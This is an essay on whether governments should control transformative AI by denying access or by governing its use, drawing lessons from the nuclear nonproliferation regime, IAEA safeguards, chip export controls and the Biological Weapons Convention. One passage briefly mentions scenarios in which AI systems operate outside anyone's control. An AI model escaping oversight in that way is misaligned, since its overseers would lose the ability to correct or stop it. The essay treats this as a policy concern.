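# Denial or governance: choosing a model for controlling transformative AI

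## Two ways to control a dangerous technology

A government has two basic models for controlling a dangerous technology. Under the denial model, it tries to keep others from getting the technology or the inputs needed to build it. Under the governance model, it lets others build and use the technology under agreed rules and checks that they comply. States have usually combined the two models to control nuclear energy, disease agents, toxic chemicals and aircraft. Officials now face the same choice over very powerful artificial intelligence (AI).

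Too much regulation of transformative AI could forfeit its benefits, and too little could be disastrous for public safety and national security. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think this dilemma is partly false, because some policies add a good deal of safety without hindering innovation much. They recommend that governments build institutions, information channels and legal powers now, and avoid heavy rules in the short term. Governments that follow this advice would still have to choose between the two models later.

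### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition goes back to two 2016 blog posts by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encounter the definition imagine too small a change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. An AI system can be profitable or dangerous without changing society nearly that much. Because the definition depends on a system's consequences, nobody can confirm that a system is transformative until those consequences arrive, and by then some ways of controlling it may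 no longer work.

A technology is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and harmful or military ends, but people disagree about which technologies qualify. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) note that some security experts apply the label to anything with a possible military future, while many scientists and entrepreneurs working on civilian products reject such hypothetical worries. Their example is imaging satellites, which have many commercial uses, help states verify arms control agreements, and make weapons more accurate. That accuracy can look like a benefit or a threat, depending on whose weapons they are.

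Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include software and data centres. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

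A chokepoint is a scarce input or production step that anyone who wants the technology must rely on. In AI, the usual candidate is the advanced chip. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes a concentrated supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from a single manufacturer, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips. Model weights are harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing and no one can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

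### Denial and governance

Four questions separate the two models.

| Question | Denial | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may have the technology? | Nobody, or only approved holders | Anyone who accepts the rules |
| What do the controls cover? | Possession, along with key materials, equipment and knowledge | Design, testing and use |
| Who checks? | Mostly the deniers: export licensing offices, customs, intelligence agencies | A regulator or inspectorate that the users have agreed to admit |
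| What happens to violators? | Loss of supply, sanctions, sometimes sabotage or attack | Loss of a licence, of market access or of technical help |

Denial and governance differ in practice largely because their controls cover different parties. Denial is aimed at those who don't yet have the technology, and it requires the denier to control something they need. Under governance, parties that have the technology or soon will must accept verification, meaning inspection or measurement to check whether a party is keeping a commitment. Deniers also monitor their targets, but usually without their consent.

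The penalties also differ. Gallagher and colleagues count military attack and sabotage among the tools of denial, and cite Stuxnet, the cyberattack on the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Under governance, a violator typically loses something the rules had given it. This works reasonably well within a country, where a regulator can ground an airline, but less well between states. Gallagher and colleagues regard responding effectively to cheating as an especially difficult part of any cooperative arrangement.

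Denial can be universal, as in a global ban, or selective, which lets some actors keep the technology while denying it to others. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, makes much the same distinction between technologies that states can ban outright and those they can restrict to a small group, as they did with nuclear weapons.

Which form is politically possible depends largely on whether powerful states want the technology. According to Trager, chemical and biological weapons were comparatively easy to ban because some powerful countries thought their other weapons worked better. Trager is pessimistic about controlling what powerful states do want, writing that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." For autonomous weapons, Trager therefore favours a club in which a few states may develop and even stockpile the technology.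 Members would have a reason to stop it from spreading, and security guarantees could reassure the states outside. If this is right, a universal ban on transformative AI would be hard to achieve, since the states best able to build it also expect to gain the most from it.

A club solves only part of the problem, however. Keeping AI from terrorists and hostile governments helps if the main danger is that they will misuse it. But Bengio and colleagues also describe scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Selective denial does little about that danger if the club's own members build the system. People who worry most about misuse and people who worry most about loss of control can both favour denial and still want quite different policies.

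### Four approaches from the history of export controls

Denial and governance are shorthand labels. Gallagher and colleagues at the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) developed the closest formal version of them, based on the history of American controls on dual-use technology. They distinguish four approaches.

In *unilateral access denial*, one country acts alone to try to keep a technology from all others. The United States did this with the atomic bomb in the late 1940s, withholding what it knew even from Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the wartime project. This approach is weak because other countries can do their own research.

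In the *allies versus adversaries* model, like-minded countries trade and collaborate to build up their group's military, economic and scientific power, and refuse to do so with potential enemies. After the Second World War, the United States helped rebuild Western Europe while pressing the countries it aided to withhold sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. This approach gets harder to sustain as the allies learn to make the technology themselves and form their own views about whether denial is worth the lost sales.

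In the *suppliers against seekers* model, the countries and companies that already have the technology, including rivals, coordinate to keep it from seekers that might misuse it, even when those seekers are their own allies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from 1974, included both the United States and the Soviet Union. This approach can work for a time if the suppliers stay united, but it causes resentment among those denied the technology and gives them a motive to develop it themselves.

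*Cooperative management* lets countries trade in a technology and develop their own if all the relevant parties agree on rules for acceptable use and accept safeguards or other forms of transparency. The leading example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Unilateral access denial, allies versus adversaries and suppliers against seekers differ in who does the denying, which may be a single country, a bloc, or the suppliers as a group. They count as denial because in all of them the holders rely on secrecy and on withholding information, materials or products, and the target has no say in the matter. They act on supply. Gallagher and colleagues describe cooperative management as mainly a strategy for reducing demand. It tries to weaken the security fears that make a state want a dangerous capability, and to strengthen the norms against having one. (They judge the cooperative arrangements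 of the past weaker than some governments wished, but more durable than denial.)

For AI, the scheme needs a separate category for universal denial. All of its denial approaches are selective, because whoever does the denying keeps the technology. A worldwide ban that also binds those who impose it has no obvious place among them, and Gallagher and colleagues treat the agreed controls on chemical and biological technologies as cooperative management. That is reasonable enough for a study of trade controls. But a treaty under which nobody may build a certain AI system is very different from one that lets anyone build it after passing an inspection, even though both depend on consent.

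### Precedents and mixtures

Advocates of denial usually cite the nuclear and biological weapons regimes, and advocates of governance usually cite civil aviation and the ban on chemical weapons. Most regimes, however, mix the two models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept inspections and receive help with peaceful nuclear programmes. States that supply nuclear technology have added their own export controls.

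People can therefore describe the same regime in nearly opposite terms. Gallagher and colleagues classify the treaty as cooperative management. AI Frontiers treats the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and would prefer AI policy to follow bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinate the safe use of things that many people already have. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear and chemical regimes together as the strongest precedents for binding commitments with technical inspections. The chemical regime can also be described either way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) offers a strong analogy for controlling compute in that regime's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, which is a technique of denial.

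So it helps to ask the four questions separately about the weapon, its ingredients and its peaceful uses. For nuclear technology, the answers differ fairly clearly. Most states are not allowed to have a bomb, but they are allowed to have uranium under safeguards and to run a power station. AI is harder to divide this way because the dangerous product and the useful one may be the same set of weights, distinguished only by what the user requests.

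Some critics object to denial chiefly because of the effort and money needed to enforce it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and continuing investment. It adds that extraordinary measures tend to rest on emergency declarations or executive orders, which escape the usual democratic checks. The objection about accountability seems sound, but the one about effort and money also applies to governance, since a regime with real inspections would need a treaty, an agency and a great deal of diplomacy too.

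### Deep uncertainty

An official managing risk in the ordinary way would estimate how likely and how bad each harm would be under each model, then choose the model with the lower expected harm. A fire insurer sets premiums this way, using years of claims that show roughly what share of houses burn and what a fire costs. Suppose the official must decide whether to cut off a rival country's supply of AI chips. One adviser expects the cut-off to hold the rival back for years, while another expects it to push the rival into building its own chip industry. The advisers disagree about how the world works as well as about the odds, and they have no body of similar cases to settle the argument.

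Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about the conceptual model, or how the main forces in a system affect one another, and any one of these disagreements is enough. Transformative AI seems to involve all of them. Winter and Bullock say it is unknown what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society can best capture the benefits while limiting the risks. Even people who agreed on every forecast might disagree about how many medical advances to delay for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

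Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Policymakers who act early may impose useless rules, while those who wait may allow serious harm, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. The timing is particularly awkward for denial. Gallagher and colleagues observe that a technology in early development is hard to monitor but in other respects easier to control than one already widely sold. The best time to withhold a technology therefore tends to come when officials know least about it.

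### What a historical analogy has to do

No one has yet had to control transformative AI, so policymakers look to older technologies to predict which controls will hold. This means taking a control that held or failed in the past, identifying the feature of the technology or the politics that explains the result, and checking whether AI shares that feature.

The comparison of chips with uranium is the best-known case. Limits on enriched uranium and plutonium work because a nuclear weapon requires one or the other, and neither is widely available. Advanced chips are also physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so perhaps governments can control them in the same way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports two weaknesses in this argument. Chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect.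 The release of model weights also has no direct nuclear parallel, and their spread could undermine even good chip controls.

AI Frontiers goes further and argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. It cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up. That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Smuggling and catching up make control of an input incomplete and temporary, and the same article accepts that export controls gain some time. The value of a few years' delay depends on how a government intends to use it.

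Any such prediction rests on thin evidence. Hatz notes that scholars of the nuclear case have only one history to study and cannot observe what would have happened without the controls. Most of the works in the review use the analogy for less than prediction. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, collect warnings about what failed, or use the bold proposals of the 1940s to widen the range of ideas that people will take seriously. Hatz argues that the analogy can serve these purposes even if the technologies differ greatly, and that a mismatch can itself be instructive. This is fair, although a review of works that set out to learn from nuclear history was likely to find the exercise worthwhile. An official choosing between denial and governance still has to judge whether the controls would hold, and the differences between the technologies matter a great deal to that judgment.

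Comparing several regimes helps somewhat. States banned biological weapons without inspections and chemical weapons with them, so how the two bans have fared is some evidence of what inspection adds. The evidence is imperfect because the temptation to cheat differed even before inspections began. Trager notes that states gave the chemical ban a monitoring system because they thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield.

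## Nuclear weapons and the nonproliferation regime

Since 1945, governments have alternated between denying others nuclear technology and governing its use, usually switching after the previous approach disappointed them. The choice is awkward because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both come from equipment that also serves power stations. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to 4 or 5 percent for ordinary reactor fuel, and the same machines can raise it to the 90 percent or so that weapon designers prefer. Plutonium forms in reactors as they run, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel.

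### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons came closer to universal denial than anything states have adopted since. In early 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, recommended an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The group thought inspecting national plants was a poor method of control, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now relies on it, as a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant, notes. The group also wanted the authority to work at the forefront of the field because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

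President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added fixed penalties for violators and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The original report had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons to come first.

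The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *international control* treats it as dead by early 1947.

Some explanations of the Baruch Plan's failure stress its terms. In Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Zaidi and Dafoe add Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. But Stalin had begun a crash bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko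 said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and knew Truman would not give up the American ones. If Gromyko was right, fairer terms would probably have failed too.

That left secrecy, which did not last long. In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and no earlier than 1950. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, writes in *Asterisk* magazine that the Soviets tested their first bomb just months later.

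### From sharing to a treaty

President Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 with Atoms for Peace, a programme under which the United States supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises to use them peacefully. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to military use. This applied the governance model to civilian technology, though Robichaud also sees it as an exercise in American soft power. The programme also spread the physical ability to build weapons. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make a bomb once it could.

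The two superpowers both feared a world with many nuclear states. They began serious negotiations in 1965 and had the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ready in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to pass on nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, for which the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can expect help with it. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

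Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on these terms only because they were by then vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. The treaty's early coverage was poor, and Robichaud compares the treaty of those years to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, also stayed out at first.

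India, which has never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The exporting countries responded with more denial. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the main suppliers began meeting in London to agree on guidelines for the most sensitive exports. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each member applies them through its own export laws. From then on, a state could comply fully with the NPT and still find no one willing to sell it an enrichment plant.

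### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They resemble a financial audit, but track uranium and plutonium instead of money.

1. **Declaration.** The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each facility that handles it.
2. **Accounting.** Each facility keeps books on what enters and leaves. At intervals, the operator measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books.
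3. **Inspection.** Inspectors examine the books, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the material.
4. **Evaluation.** The IAEA judges whether measurement error can explain any gap. If it cannot, and the state offers no good explanation, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

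The central calculation is simple:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock*

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg. The books should show 400 kg. If the operator measures 397 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Some gap nearly always appears, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to pipes.

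The IAEA judges whether an amount of unaccounted-for material matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also sets how often inspectors should verify each material, based on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon, and for highly enriched uranium this is normally every month.

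Accounting gets harder as plants get bigger. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants, the IAEA therefore has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are there most of the time.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted safeguards. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and confirmed that the declared material was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. The safeguards had worked roughly as designed, in that inspectors checked the accuracy of Iraq's declaration but did little to check whether it was complete.

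Export controls had also missed the programme. One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium used large electromagnets, a technique from the Manhattan Project that the United States had long since abandoned and declassified, and few exporters were watching for the parts.

Governments then strengthened both kinds of control. In 1992 the suppliers' group added dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, to its lists. Its members also stopped most nuclear sales to non-nuclear-weapon states that would not put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. Those that sign must also declare their uranium mines, factories for enrichment equipment and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic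 traces of enriched uranium.

The IAEA cannot force states to accept the Additional Protocol. By Robichaud's count, 140 had accepted it by 2023. Iran applied it on and off and stopped in 2021. Even under the protocol, a state may legally build enrichment and reprocessing plants that bring it close to a bomb. Robichaud thinks a careful cheater with enough patience would probably succeed.

### The forecast and the record

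In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. Nine states have it today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

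Kennedy relied on a secret study from Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel acquired them by then, and India tested a device in 1974, a year after that date. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. The list of likely candidates was fairly good. The worst error was expecting that many more states would soon follow as costs fell.

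The Central Intelligence Agency made a similar mistake after India's test, when it listed ten more countries with the means and motive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up.

It is harder to say how much credit the regime deserves. Kennedy was describing what might happen if nothing changed, and the fear he expressed helped produce the treaty. But the forecasters also assumed that states able to build a bomb would build one, which may have been wrong even without a treaty. The regime has also done little to restrain the states that already had weapons. By Robichaud's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union together still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

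### Barriers or lack of demand

Few states may have nuclear weapons because bombs are hard to make and suppliers made it harder, or because most governments did not want one. The first explanation supports denial as a model for controlling transformative AI, while the second suggests that denial did less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than its supporters believe.

Robichaud mostly attributes the limited spread of nuclear weapons to governance rather than denial. North Korea and Pakistan show that a fairly poor country can build the bomb if it is willing to make the sacrifices, and about two dozen countries have kept some of the capability as a hedge without building a weapon. Sweden, Canada and Australia all considered the bomb early on and decided against it. Robichaud credits this restraint to security guarantees from the superpowers, a growing norm against the weapons, and regional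 treaties that let neighbours reassure one another that none was building them.

The case for supply barriers rests on the experience of states that did want the bomb. Iraq and Libya spent years trying to get one and never did. Pakistan succeeded, but its chief enrichment scientist, A.Q. Khan, needed stolen designs and a smuggling network. Controls slowed such states' programmes, leaving more time for wars, sanctions or changes of policy that could end them.

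The evidence mostly suggests that few states have nuclear weapons because few wanted them. Japan has a large civilian nuclear industry and tonnes of plutonium, so a shortage of materials cannot explain why it has no bomb. But pressure from other states partly shaped demand. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon weapons work. Controls also made the bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to pursue, which presumably deterred some governments from trying.

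Scholars also disagree about whether sharing civilian technology helped the bomb to spread. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that it did, because civilian aid trains engineers, lowers the cost of a later weapons programme and tempts leaders who feel threatened. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers a narrower and more dangerous kind of help, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants or bomb designs. Nicholas Miller replied in a 2017 article that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to weapons. He argued that they raise a state's technical ability, but also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give the state a power industry that sanctions could cripple.

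India is a clear case of civilian nuclear aid contributing to a bomb. The broader statistics are less decisive, partly because a government that wants a weapon has good reason to ask for a civilian reactor. The danger probably depends on what the supplier shares. A power reactor running on imported fuel helps a state build a weapon much less than an enrichment plant does.

### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

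Iran is the regime's current test, and it is going badly. A 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 percent. By the IAEA's figures, Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with the IAEA director general's warning of up to ten bombs, reported in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

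On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, when a twelve-day Israeli and American bombing campaign began. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By mid-November 2026, the agency had gone seventeen months without verifying a stockpile it should check monthly. It did inspect the Bushehr power station in September.

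The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026. Iran now says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but it has told the IAEA that it intends to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow. At the agency's November board meeting, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026). The head of an Iranian parliamentary committee told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that bills to leave the NPT were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership. The only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty is North Korea, which did so in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

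Through inspections, the IAEA knew how much uranium Iran had and where it was. The strikes deprived the agency of that knowledge, although their supporters can fairly point out that inspections never stopped Iran from accumulating the uranium. Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor in Iraq is an earlier parallel. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret, more determined weapons effort.

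The treaty's members have also struggled to agree, and their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

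The NPT is still in force, with no expiry date and nearly universal membership. But SIPRI describes the regime as weakening, and it is getting harder to answer the complaint that the nuclear states have not kept their side of the bargain.

### The comparison with AI chips

Advocates of controlling compute compare chips to fissile material. Robichaud accepts the basic comparison because training an advanced model takes large numbers of chips in data centres that outsiders can locate and observe. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, copies the nuclear bargain quite closely. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict other countries' access to chips and other essential inputs.

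In an AI Frontiers article against the nuclear framework, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object that nuclear material is finite and concentrated in a few places, while AI knowledge can be copied indefinitely. This overstates how tight the nuclear chokepoint was. Uranium ore is fairly common, and Pakistan and North Korea made their own bomb material. The scarce resource was the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which resembles the ability to make advanced chips more than they acknowledge.

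Their objection is stronger on algorithms, which keep improving and so reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The IAEA can keep using its 25 kg figure because physics sets the amount a bomb needs. A regulator that chose an equivalent figure for compute would have to keep lowering it, which would gradually bring more ordinary users under the rules.

Chip inspectors would also lack a measurement that nuclear inspectors depend on. A uranium sample shows its level of enrichment, and 60 percent is hard to explain as fuel for a power station, but a chip looks the same whatever model it is training. Baker, another scholar in Hatz's review, is more hopeful and thinks governments could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on hardware and developed the methods early. Starting early is important because safeguards took decades to reach their present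 form, and the discovery in Iraq came 23 years after the treaty.

Horowitz and Kahn raise two further differences between nuclear technology and AI, generality and strategic value. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a state that goes without it loses relatively little, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position, but the value of AI rises by degrees, so a country with somewhat worse models still gets much of the benefit. These differences weaken the case for denying access to today's commercial systems. The argument is less persuasive for transformative AI, because Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven, but it is the possibility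 that most worries advocates of denial.

American officials have called AI development a second Manhattan Project. Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), thinks such comparisons are steering policy off course when the government needs time to deal with the dangers of AI. Gibbons does find one useful parallel, in the concentration of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The harm from AI, though, would come from many users misusing a model after its release. Because nuclear weapons states do not sell their weapons to the public, the NPT could work through promises between governments. A similar treaty for AI would depend on how well each government controlled its own companies, which fits the view in LaRoche and Panda's *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*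 (2026) that governing AI at home is the more urgent task.

Hatz replies to such critics that the analogy has uses beyond supplying an institution to copy. Some of the 43 works use nuclear history to learn what to avoid. Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of a long secret lead. Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals and found that the more complex technologies required close cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Both lessons depend on how states and organisations behave, and the nuclear record is probably a better guide to that than to how chips differ from uranium. A policymaker could accept every technical difference that Horowitz and Kahn describe and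 still learn from the Baruch Plan that a rival is unlikely to sign an agreement that leaves it permanently behind.

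## The ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it sets the same rule for every member, so it comes close to universal denial. However, it denies members only the weapons, and they keep their laboratories, equipment and, in many cases, the germs.

### What the treaty forbids

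Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or any equipment for using them as weapons. They also may not help anyone else do so. The treaty does not itself outlaw their use in war, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned (Cross 2021).

The treaty allows a laboratory to hold anthrax bacteria for a vaccine but not for a weapon. Analysts call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion, and it extends the ban to germs that nobody has yet discovered, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a bulletin on the treaty's meetings. But an inspector who found anthrax bacteria would still have to work out what their owner meant to do with them.

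The treaty also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful ends. According to Harris (2016) in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the tension between this promise and the duty not to spread weapons has been a major source of conflict between developed and developing countries ever since.

### Why it has no inspections

Governments had long negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. In 1969 Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and the United States supported it over Soviet objections. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations, the United States argued that biological weapons seemed easier to ban. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and kept them to deter attack, so many states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the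 same.

President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty banning them in March 1971. American officials thought it unlikely that Moscow would agree to on-site verification, according to Cross. The United States lost little by signing a treaty without inspections because it had already given up its biological weapons. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

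### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built the world's largest biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that Soviet leaders chose to use new genetic techniques to develop weapons at about the time Nixon was ending the American programme. By Harris's account, the Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people at its peak. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, it had five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation.

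The programme stayed hidden largely because genuine civilian laboratories do similar work with similar equipment. Foreign governments had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no outsider had the right to check. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. Kremlin records in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up while they rebuffed American and British protests. Russia's president had admitted the truth about Sverdlovsk by the time *The Spectator* (1993) named Pasechnik.

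Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, study past security agreements for lessons about AI and conclude from cases like this one that verification is essential. The Soviet case shows that a promise was not enough, but it is less clear that inspections would have exposed the programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was military, but Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for. Without his information, they might have seen only a large pharmaceutical industry. A right to inspect would have been most useful in 1979, when everyone knew where to look.

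Inspections in Iraq also had mixed results. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers than any ordinary treaty would grant. They still took about four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons, and they succeeded partly by showing that it had imported much more growth medium than its hospitals could use.

Inspections can also reassure countries that their rivals are complying. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped. Because the treaty had no inspections, the United States had no good way to prove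 that it had stopped.

### The collapse of 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded members to reconsider. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a protocol, or legal addition to the treaty, and by 2001 its chairman had produced a 218-page compromise text. Under it, states would have declared some of their biological facilities, and inspectors would have visited a selection of them.

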